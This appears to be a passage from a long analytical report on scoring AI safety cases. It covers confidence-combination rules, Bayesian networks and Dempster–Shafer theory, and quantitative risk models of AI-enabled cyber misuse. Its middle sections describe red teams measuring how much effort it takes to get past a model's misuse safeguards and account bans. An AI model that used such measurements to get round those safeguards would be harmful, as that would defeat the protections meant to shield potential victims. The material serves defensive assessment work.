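P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If learning that A is true would not change the assessor's opinion of B, the last term is simply P(B). For n premises with confidences c₁ to cₙ, this gives the product rule:

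confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The rule assumes that the premises are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is reasonable for a side-claim, because people normally take the side-claim for granted when they judge a subclaim.

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. The step fails if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that can't exceed the individual chances added together:

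confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

This is a lower limit on confidence in the whole case, not an estimate of it. For two premises at 90% each, the limit is 80%, while the product rule gives 81%.

Adding the doubts together doesn't require them to be independent. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence among the rule's assumptions and write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. Adding the two 10% doubts counts twice any situation in which both premises are false, so the sum is exact only if the premises can never be false together. If the doubts are independent, both premises are false 1% of the time and the total doubt is 19%, which is the product rule's answer. If the premises are always false together, the total doubt is 10%. The mistake doesn't change their results, but it could lead an assessor to reject the sum because the premises are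 related, which is when the sum is most useful.

### Both rules on the seven-day fragment

Barrett and colleagues invented a confidence value for each of the fragment's seven components. The table shows six of these values and the result of combining them under each rule.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Side-claim about the evidence | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
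| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

The seventh component is W2.2.1, the side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay, at 0.8. The product rule gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.17

and the sum of doubts gives

0.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 3 = −0.5.

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which makes the result negative. A probability can't be negative, so Barrett and colleagues round it up to zero. The rule guarantees nothing once the doubts add up to more than 1, so a result of zero doesn't mean that the seven-day claim is false.

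The probability that all seven premises are true also can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, which here is 0.6. Without knowing how the premises are related, an assessor can say only that the probability of all seven being true is between 0 and 0.6.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exactly right for this example. The developer has five days to update the safety case after detecting an attack, so the 0.81 is already the probability of a timely update given detection, and the same goes for the shutdown. Their figure is 0.218 because they leave out W2.2.1. Their argument works only if the person who estimated the 0.81 was imagining a company that had just detected an attack on time. Such a company is probably better run than average, so the right figure may be higher.

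Even an exact product measures only how likely the premises are to be true together. The seven-day claim can be true when one of them is false. If detection takes two days but the update takes four, the system is still offline by day seven. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance of meeting the deadline when some premise fails. Confidence in the claim is then

0.174 + 0.826 × 0.3 = 0.42.

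That is still far too low for a release decision, but it is more than twice the product.

### How sure each component has to be

Barrett and colleagues also asked how much confidence each of the seven components would need for the fragment to reach 95%. If all seven have equal confidence, the product rule requires 0.95^(1/7), or 99.27%, for each. The sum of doubts allows each component one-seventh of the 5 percentage points of doubt, so each needs 99.29%. Both figures round to 99.3%.

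A complete safety case has many more components. The table extends the calculation, and the two rules agree to the number of digits shown.

| Components | Each needs, for 95% overall | For 99% overall | For 99.9% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.86% | 99.986% |
| 50 | 99.90% | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.99% | 99.999% |

In a 95% case with 100 components, each component can have a one in 2,000 chance of being wrong. These chances can differ, but one weak component leaves less room for error in the rest. If one of the seven is at 96%, it accounts for 4 of the 5 percentage points of allowed error, and the other six need about 99.8% each.

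Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% confidence to be extremely hard to reach for claims about how people and organisations will behave. It would also be hard to check that an expert's 99.3% judgements are accurate. An expert who is right 99.3% of the time is wrong about once in 140 judgements, while one who is right only 95% of the time still has a 21% chance of getting 30 test questions in a row right. A track record of 30 questions would therefore not reliably distinguish the two experts.

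### Why a more thorough case can score lower

Under both rules, adding a premise that is at all uncertain lowers the total. Leaving out W2.2.1 raises Bloomfield and Rushby's own figure for the fragment from 0.174 to 0.218, although the risk of a slow handover between teams is the same whether or not anyone writes it down. Omitting an assumption in effect gives it 100% confidence. A developer whose case will be judged by its score therefore has a reason to hide assumptions, and an assessor who compares two developers' scores may prefer the developer that thought less about what could go wrong.

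Confidence falls quickly as a case grows. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, each held with 99% confidence, which gives 96% confidence in the parent claim. If each of those four premises is in turn the conclusion of a similar step, confidence in the top claim falls to 85% with two levels of steps, 52% with three and 7% with four.

They reply that more steps can still give higher confidence, because smaller steps are easier to justify. For example, DO-178C requires developers of critical aircraft software to check the code against detailed requirements, and the detailed requirements against general ones. Developers of less critical software can check the code directly against the general requirements. Two small steps at 97% each give 94% together, which is better than one large step at 90%. This is a good answer when an author divides an existing step,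 but it doesn't help when the author adds a missing assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask why modern aircraft are so safe if such calculations give them low scores. Part of their answer is that flight-control software recalculates its outputs many times a second, so it soon corrects the effects of a rare fault, and that duplicated systems outvote errors. This should give AI developers little reassurance, because an attacker who finds a rare fault in a model's safeguards will use it again and tell others.

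### Adjusting the result by hand

Assurance 2.0 lets assessors multiply a calculated confidence by a factor, or replace it, when they think the rule gives the wrong value for a step. In a 2025 example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.95 because the inference from test coverage to the absence of unreachable code is itself open to doubt. Such a reduction is easy to defend because it amounts to adding one more premise.

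Increases are harder to justify. Raising the fragment from 0.174 to 0.95 would take a factor of about 5.5, and no general statement about good engineering could support that. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to reproduce, and suggest limiting them or requiring a written justification. The 30% in the calculation above is a better kind of adjustment because it is an explicit estimate of how often the system would be offline in time even if a premise failed, and a critic can dispute that estimate.

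### Separate lines of evidence

Confidence can rise when two lines of evidence support the same claim and either would be enough. If an assessor is 90% confident that each line establishes the claim, and the lines fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so combined confidence is 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the product of doubts.

The result depends heavily on independence. Criminal chat groups and security teams' reports, for instance, would both miss an attacker who tells nobody and whose victims notice nothing. Let s be the chance that a shared cause like this defeats both lines. If each line still has a total doubt of 10%, the chance that both fail is

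s + (0.1 − s)²/(1 − s).

| Chance that a shared cause defeats both lines | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98.2% |
| 2% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 90.0% |

A 1% chance of a shared failure almost doubles the remaining doubt, and at 5% nearly half of the benefit has gone.

An assessor's initial opinion can also act as a shared cause. Suppose they were 80% confident before seeing any evidence, and either of two lines of evidence alone would raise this to 90%. Each line then raises the odds from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. If the lines are independent given whether the claim is true, both together give odds of 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20:1, which is 95% confidence. Multiplying the two 10% doubts would give 99%, because that method counts the initial 80% twice, once with each line of evidence.

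Bloomfield and Rushby put the independence assumption in a side-claim and multiply by confidence in it, which can give odd results. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that software contains no unreachable code and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. The product of doubts is 0.5%, so combined confidence is 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are adequately diverse and independent, the result drops to about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak, but 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a favourable second analysis shouldn't make the test results worse. The multiplication treats the argument as worthless if the methods turn out to overlap, when the assessor would still have the 95% from testing. Allowing for that gives

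0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

More evidence for the three subclaims would not be enough to make the seven-day fragment convincing. A second, independent line of evidence for each subclaim, as strong as the first, would raise the product from 17% to 32%. Even perfect evidence would raise it only to 40%, because the four side-claims multiply to 0.40. The developer would also have to show that its emergency drills resemble real emergencies and that its teams hand over without delay.

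The same principle applies to the design of the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) advises engineers who can't be sure of one component to add another that compensates for it, such as a separate guard with strong assurance that checks the system's behavior as it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this approach in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined. Developers were relying on trying to break the model and then adjusting it.

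### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. Both rules give very low figures for large arguments and almost entirely ignore how the argument works. Their newer method bases the calculation on why a step has several subclaims. The table applies this method to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

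| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important situation | 85% |
| All support the same conclusion, and the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest | 90% |
| All support the same conclusion, and they fail independently | 99.7% |

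The same three estimates can therefore give a confidence in the whole case anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how they are interpreted. An assessor who sees only the final figure cannot tell which interpretation the developer chose, so the developer should state and justify it at every step.

The average in the third row is the easiest to misuse. It is correct when the system will meet just one of the situations. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. But a publicly released model faces attackers who target power companies, hospitals and banks in the same year. The claim that it can't help any of them is true only if all three subclaims are true. If the subclaims are independent, the same confidences multiply to 68%.

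### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A Bayesian network can represent relationships that these rules leave out. It is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect which and a table of probabilities for each. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget, staff and research may support detection, updating and shutdown. Suppose, then, that there is an even chance that the company is well prepared for emergencies. The figures below are invented, but their averages match those in the fragment.

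| | Well prepared | Badly prepared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on time | 80% | 16% | 48% |
| Update on time | 95% | 67% | 81% |
| Shutdown on time | 90% | 22% | 56% |
| All three | 68% | 2% | 35% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 22%, but the network gives 35%, because the successes tend to occur together. A shared cause therefore raises confidence when every premise has to be true and lowers it when the premises are meant to back each other up.

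These networks need a lot of numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that one published method requires two inputs for every node. An industrial safety case can have around 500 nodes, so somebody would have to choose and defend about 1,000 numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby add that software can't generate a useful network from the safety case, because the case doesn't record how its subclaims depend on one another. They recommend networks only for steps with complicated dependencies.

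Mistakes are also harder to spot in a network, because few readers will rebuild one, while anyone with a calculator can check a multiplication. Bloomfield and Rushby work through a network for software testing in which a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing when the method for judging test results is correct, and a 30% chance when it is not. They report that a faulty program passes 33% of the time. The overall figure has to lie between 5% and 30%, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

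Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor might put 0.6 on the claim that monitoring detects attacks within a day, put 0.1 on its being false, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The theory describes this as a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.9. An ordinary probability of 0.6 would imply 0.4 against the claim, even though 0.3 of that reflects a lack of evidence, which more research could settle. For a release decision, the cautious choice is to compare the belief with the threshold.

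The theory's standard method for combining sources, Dempster's rule, can go badly wrong when the sources disagree. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that a criminal gang carried out an attack, another is 99% sure that a foreign state did, and both give the remaining 1% to an insider. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting answers and assigns 100% to the insider. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules but haven't agreed on one. The theory also needs more inputs than a Bayesian network. In a recent version, Diemert and colleagues count four inputs for each leaf and three for each parent, or between 1,500 and 2,000 for a 500-node case. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory could help in judging evidence, but see no use for it in the logical steps above.

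### Implausible results and sceptical practitioners

Graydon and Holloway's 2017 criticism covers methods based on Bayesian networks and on Dempster–Shafer theory. One of their examples is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. The method under test gave 89.5% confidence in safety when there was 85% confidence that the list was complete. When they cut confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Diemert and colleagues quote Graydon and Holloway's conclusion that these methods need "further validation" before anyone is advised to use them in deciding whether to field a critical system.

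Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids these results. It multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete would reduce confidence in safety to about 0.009%. In any case, assessors who check the logic first would already have rejected the argument.

They give the same answer to an example in which 19 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, but the average is high. That answer works for a subclaim at 10%, because no careful assessor would accept it as true. It doesn't deal with cases where every subclaim is fairly likely. Twenty subclaims at 95% would each be accepted as true, and their average is 95%, but if they are independent and the parent claim needs them all, the chance that they are all true is 36%.

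Graydon and Holloway also showed that how an author divides an argument can change its score. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part would have less evidence behind it, which should lower confidence in it. A simpler defence is to weight subclaims by the share of the risk they cover. If the parts together keep half the weight, the average stays at 72.5% however many there are.

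These replies deal with the counterexamples but don't supply the missing validation. Validation would require many safety cases with calculated confidences, and a record of which top-level claims turned out to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby's defence relies on worked examples with made-up figures. Rushby lists a more recent application, in which the British group Arcadia Impact used Assurance 2.0 to structure an external review of Google DeepMind's case that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but a single case can't show whether claims given 90% confidence are true 90% of the time.

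Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar arguments, and 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. One had a positive opinion, two had no opinion, and the views of the other three were unclear. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one too. One interviewee worried about having to explain to a regulator where a figure of 86% came from.

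The interviewers recruited people through their own professional contacts, so 13 out of 19 is not a reliable estimate for the whole profession. Only two of the 19 had used a quantitative method on a real system. One of them was the supporter, who found that experts gave better answers when asked to correct an arbitrary starting figure than when asked to produce one from nothing. None of the 13 critics was known to have used such a method. Their doubts may still be correct, but they are mostly reasons for not trying the methods rather than reports that the methods failed.

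The practitioners interviewed relied on other methods instead. All 19 used reviews by colleagues or independent experts, and 12 used defeaters. One participant's organisation began searching for defeaters after writing safety cases for several releases of a product, and found about 25 problems it had missed, around 12 of which were not easy to fix. A calculation based on the earlier safety cases would have left out all of these problems.

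### Comparing arguments and testing against a threshold

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to use the calculated figures mainly for comparison. Even if the calculation understates confidence in every argument in much the same way, it can still show which of two arguments is stronger, or how much confidence a developer would lose by dropping an expensive test. Bloomfield and Rushby expect people to make the final decision by weighing several kinds of evidence about the case, rather than basing it directly on a calculated probability.

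Comparisons are fair only if the same assessors judge both arguments, in similar detail and with the same rule for combining estimates. The rule can change which argument ranks higher. An argument that needs two independent premises at 50% each scores 25% by the product rule, while one with premises at 90% and 20% scores 18%. If the assessor instead adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, the first scores 0% and the second 10%. Assessors should be wary of any ranking that reverses when the rule changes.

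Ten of the 19 practitioners mentioned the difficulty of interpreting a calculated figure, such as knowing whether 0.82 is enough. A threshold set in advance from the tolerable harm answers that question, but it requires an absolute number. Upper and lower bounds on the combined confidence can sometimes show whether the argument meets the threshold, without assuming that the premises are independent. If any necessary premise is below the threshold, the argument can't meet it. The fragment therefore fails a 95% threshold, because its weakest component is at 60%. If one minus the sum of the doubts is above the threshold, the argument passes however the premises are related, provided that the individual confidences are right.

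That proviso is demanding. Suppose the developer needs 98.5% confidence that its safeguards stop all but 1 campaign in 200, and its argument has 20 premises whose doubts add up to 1.2%. The sum of doubts gives 98.8% confidence, which is enough. Another assessor who is 0.1 percentage points less sure of each premise would get 96.8% and reject the case.

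## Arguing for a stated probability of harm

In an internal assessment, the developer can claim that the release adds at most a stated amount or probability of harm, instead of making a flat claim for outsiders to score. It can support the figure with a risk model, a calculation that starts with the people who might attempt an attack and ends with the damage they would do. Assessors then have to decide whether to trust the calculation.

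### From hours of effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help attackers if it had no safeguards, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. The safety case's top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the model does not cause expected harm above a limit T. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and the developer can measure it in deaths or dollars per year.

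In the running example, a 0.002 chance per year of a billion-dollar attack is an expected harm of $2 million a year. Converting to expected harm loses information, because 2,000 frauds of $1,000 each also come to $2 million. A regulator mainly worried about disasters should therefore ask for the probability and the size of the harm separately.

To gather evidence, the developer first pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the stages of an attack, and each tester tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. The developer records the hours each tester spends and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as useful as the answer from the model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of effort.

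The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for other weaknesses. In the main test, the developer bans nobody, but it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If it takes three days, the developer adds 15 days to the score of a tester it would have banned five times. The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a trend line.

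The trend line alone doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as the main obstacle to using such tests in release decisions, since a developer needs to know how much effort corresponds to how much risk. Clymer and colleagues make the connection with an "uplift model", which needs these inputs:

- the number of attempts per year (a) and the average damage from a successful one (D);
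- how long attackers keep trying before they give up, as a distribution f(t);
- the chance of success after time t, both with no AI model and with the unprotected one;
- the number of harmful requests per day (Q) that an attacker would make to the unprotected model;
- the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, E(r), from the red team.

Expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

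where p(t) is the chance of success in the scenario under study. Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. An attacker who would have made r requests in r/Q days now needs E(r) more days to reach the same chance of success:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The uplift is the expected harm with the protected model minus the expected harm with no model. The paper's formula for expected harm with no model uses the unprotected model's success curve. This must be an error, because the uplift could then never be positive.

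### One hundred attempts a year

Clymer and colleagues leave their simulation's settings to an interactive website, so the figures below are invented. Suppose novices make 100 serious attempts a year, and each success costs $1 billion. The right-hand columns show the chance that one attempt succeeds.

| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | No AI model | No safeguards | Safeguards triple the time needed | Safeguards multiply it by nine |
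|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0% |
| 9 months | 20 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.002** | **0.1** | **0.026** | **0.004** |

If safeguards triple the time an attempt takes, somebody who works for nine months gets as far as they would have in three months without safeguards. The expected number of successes falls from 0.1 to 0.026 a year. Subtracting the 0.002 that would happen anyway leaves an uplift of 0.024, which is 12 times the regulator's limit of 0.002. Safeguards that multiply the time by nine reduce the uplift to exactly 0.002, but that still isn't enough, because a claim that equals the limit leaves no margin for uncertainty.

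In the last column, all the remaining risk comes from the 20 attempts that go on for nine months. If there were 40, the uplift would double. The result therefore depends most on an unusually persistent minority, who are hard to survey.

### Keeping the estimate current

Because safeguards can weaken after release, Clymer and colleagues have their developer follow three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to whatever outsiders have published or are selling, and updates the estimate as results come in. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, it corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

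Suppose testers in the invented example find that evasion has become easier, and the safeguards now multiply the time needed by three instead of nine. The uplift rises from 0.002 to 0.024, so the developer knows it has to act. It can measure effort every week, but it might wait decades to learn from a billion-dollar attack that its safeguards had weakened.

Clymer and colleagues check the one-month period by simulating the sudden appearance of a method that defeats all the safeguards. Risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish their projects. With the illustrative settings, risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues say they chose the month arbitrarily.

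The three months begin when the method appears, but the safety case's one-month deadline for a correction begins only when the developer identifies the problem. If a method stays secret for more than two months, less than a month would remain for the correction.

### A poor fit for fast attacks

The simulated delay is long partly because the example concerns slow projects. An attempt counts only if a novice, meaning somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks on it, and some of the evidence in the outline is about people trying to make pathogens. Many cyberattacks are much quicker. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow if a working method lets somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. Even the limit in the seven-day fragment could be too long for an attack like that.

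The uplift model also makes six simplifying assumptions. According to the paper, some are false, but a developer can make all of them conservative. At least three look doubtful for cybercrime. The model treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a capable AI system may attract people who would never have tried otherwise. It assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes, so it misses any help in choosing a more valuable target. It also assumes that attackers gain little from making more than a fixed number of requests per day, but someone using automated hacking tools might benefit from thousands.

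The safety case must also include an argument that the model could push risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular pathway. This is hard to support for cyber misuse, because experienced criminals and governments could also use the model.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise caution when the result depends heavily on its details. Choosing a pessimistic value for every input would avoid understating the risk, but they warn that this could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Their outline of the safety case lists only expert assessment as evidence for the choice of harmful requests, the uplift model's assumptions and parameters, and the simulation's assumptions. The red team's measurements are the most solid part of the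 argument, but they supply only one of the inputs.

### A dollar figure for cyber misuse

Anterola and colleagues built a cyber model that says less about evading safeguards and more about the different kinds of attack. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds, from phishing to national-scale sabotage, and calculate for each

expected harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success.

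They take their baseline of $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and spread it over the ten kinds. Then they estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if the developer offered it through a public API, a service that lets customers send requests to a model over the internet. For ransomware attacks and takeovers of large companies' networks, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is

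5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion. Ways of releasing the model are compared by multiplying the harm from each kind of attack by a factor for how exposed the model is to misuse, with public API access set at 1.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download and modify | $135.8 billion |
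| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what it would be with public API access. All the dollar figures scale with the $500 billion baseline, so the target is about 7% at the bottom of the baseline's range and 0.7% at the top.

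### Guesses about access and volume

The 1.5% figure is a target, and Anterola and colleagues stress that it does not show that any existing safeguards meet it. The inputs are their own estimates, made before they had data to test them. Approved-customer access passes in the table because they assumed that it would cut exposure to 0.1% for the least skilled attackers and 0.5% for the next tier. If 2% remained in both tiers, the added harm would be about $1.17 billion, and approved-customer access would fail. An auditor would have to find out how often identity checks let the wrong people through, how often attackers take over legitimate accounts, and how often they get past the monitoring.

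The model's measured capability has little effect on the result. The authors use its success rate on AISI's simulated corporate network only to estimate harm from attacks on large companies, which account for $18 billion of the total. If a developer proved that its model could not take over such a network and so contributed nothing to those attacks, the estimate would fall by only about a quarter, to $49.9 billion. Most of the remaining harm comes from phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware attacks on small firms, where the authors assume that AI increases the number of attacks by 10% to 20%.

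The authors' estimate also leaves out the harm that defenders could prevent by using AI. They calculate that if defenders prevented 75% of the added harm from the two lowest tiers of attacker, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Harm from public access would still be far above $1 billion, and it stays above that threshold even with the lowest baseline. They make strong claims only about this result, which is sensible because the other results depend so much on guesses.

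### Annual totals and single disasters

Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion threshold from California's SB 53, where it applies to property damage from a single incident, and compare it with a year's total from millions of incidents. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the threshold only to indicate scale, but the mismatch can change the conclusion.

Only two of their ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and national-scale compromise, at $10 billion. They assume 1.2 extra infrastructure attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 extra national-scale attempts, each with a 0.1% chance. Together, these add about 0.0026 successes a year. Under this model, public access is therefore only about 30% above the running example's limit for billion-dollar attacks, even though it is at 68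 times the annual line.

That is little reassurance, because the paper sets these success rates low without measuring them, and its damage figures are averages. It also estimates 0.35 additional successful attacks a year through software suppliers, costing an average of $500 million each. If 1 in 20 of those cost more than $1 billion, the rate of billion-dollar attacks would rise to about 0.02 a year, ten times the limit. Estimating total annual damage doesn't require knowing how damage varies around the average, but a claim about disasters does.

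A separate risk model suggests that highly skilled attacks could do much more harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the powerful exploits such worms need, the added damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year. Anterola and colleagues attribute only about $0.25 billion to their two highest tiers of attacker. The two studies assume different capabilities, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a developer could get a very different answer depending on which one it used. The worm study relied on a small survey and fragmentary evidence, and it describes all of its estimates as highly uncertain.

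### The 2025 models behind the estimate

Anterola and colleagues took their overall method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) and some of their probabilities from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They cite the second paper as "Barrett et al. (2025)", but it is different from the paper on confidence by Barrett and colleagues that contains the seven-day fragment.

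The cyber study covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. AI can change all four. To estimate the chance of success, the study splits an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines, and multiplies together the chance of each step given success at the one before.

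The results describe risk without effective safeguards because they assume that attackers have full use of the model's dangerous abilities. Anyone making a safeguard argument would still have to show how much of that risk the safeguards remove.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small businesses. The researchers gave them test tasks at five levels of difficulty. For each level, the experts estimated ten quantities, assuming a model could solve the task at that level but nothing harder. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range each time. They could revise their answers after a group discussion.

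This takes weeks or months, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and make estimates for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks an expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values to get an average yearly loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. If every expert were certain that the average was $2 million, every result would be $2 million, even if that average came from a 0.2% chance of a billion-dollar attack. A simulation with no result above $1 billion therefore doesn't show that there is no chance of a billion-dollar loss.

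On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. A panel that underestimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage by 50% each will estimate one-eighth of the true harm. In the full calculation, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times larger than the increase based on the simulated ones. In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

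Better experiments could replace some of this judgement. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who work with ordinary tools, people who also have the AI model, and the model working alone. They criticise existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

Their preferred measure is the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance, but a risk model also needs the absolute rates. Experimenters can't ask people to attack a real hospital, so they have to use harmless substitute tasks and show that the results carry over to real attacks.

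### Doubt about the model

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation let them make top-level claims with high confidence, despite the difficulties with other ways of quantifying safety cases. This seems too optimistic. As they say, the experts' ranges express uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". If the model leaves out a kind of attack, none of the simulated results will include it.

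Anterola and colleagues estimated the probability of a successful takeover using two reasonable methods and got very different results. They first put it at 0.60, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts. They also multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps, taken from the ransomware scenario in the 2025 cyber study, and got 0.084, about a seventh of the first estimate. They use 0.60 in their total without resolving the difference.

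Suppose a developer uses a risk model to support the claim that its release adds at most 0.001 a year to the probability of a billion-dollar attack, half of what the regulator allows. If the success rate in the model is too low by a factor of seven, the true figure is 0.007. Treating this as the only possible error, the formula for required confidence gives

(0.007 − 0.002)/(0.007 − 0.001) = 83%.

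But the model could also be wrong in a way that nobody has thought of, for instance by missing a route around all the safeguards, in which case the risk would return to the unprotected 0.1 a year. An assessor who thinks there is a 10% chance of the sevenfold error and a 1% chance of the missing route should calculate

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.007 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0026.

The release fails, even though the risk in the developer's model is half the limit. The 1% chance of a missing route adds more risk than the 10% chance of a sevenfold error. To pass, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a missing route to below about 0.4%, and running the same simulation more times won't reduce it.

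### What the numbers make possible

This still helps the developer, because an assessor can weigh each possible mistake by its size. The developer needs only 83% confidence that one input is not wrong by a factor of seven, compared with 99.9% in the earlier worst case. That gives the developer a reason to investigate how wrong each input could be.

Disagreements also become easier to settle. Two people who give a flat claim 90% and 95% confidence may not know why they differ. With a risk model, they might discover that one expects 20 attackers a year to persist for nine months and the other expects 40, and then look for evidence about that number. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a small test of whether an expert would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly replacing three of the probabilities and the reasons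 for them with false ones. The expert objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer and didn't check for errors that the experts all share, but it suggests that a specialist can catch a bad input when it is written down.

The developer should divide the calculation only so far. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to connect to tests, but experts may imagine different attacks when answering them. Multiplying their answers can then give a probability for an attack that none of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than asking about the whole step.

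A numerical forecast can also be checked against what happens. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply cybercrime losses by ten and yearly losses barely change, that is evidence against the model. Billion-dollar attacks are too rare for this kind of check, but a developer can test forecasts of some of the model's inputs much sooner, such as how many hours outside testers will need to get past the safeguards next month and how many banned users will return with new accounts.

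## Raising confidence that falls short

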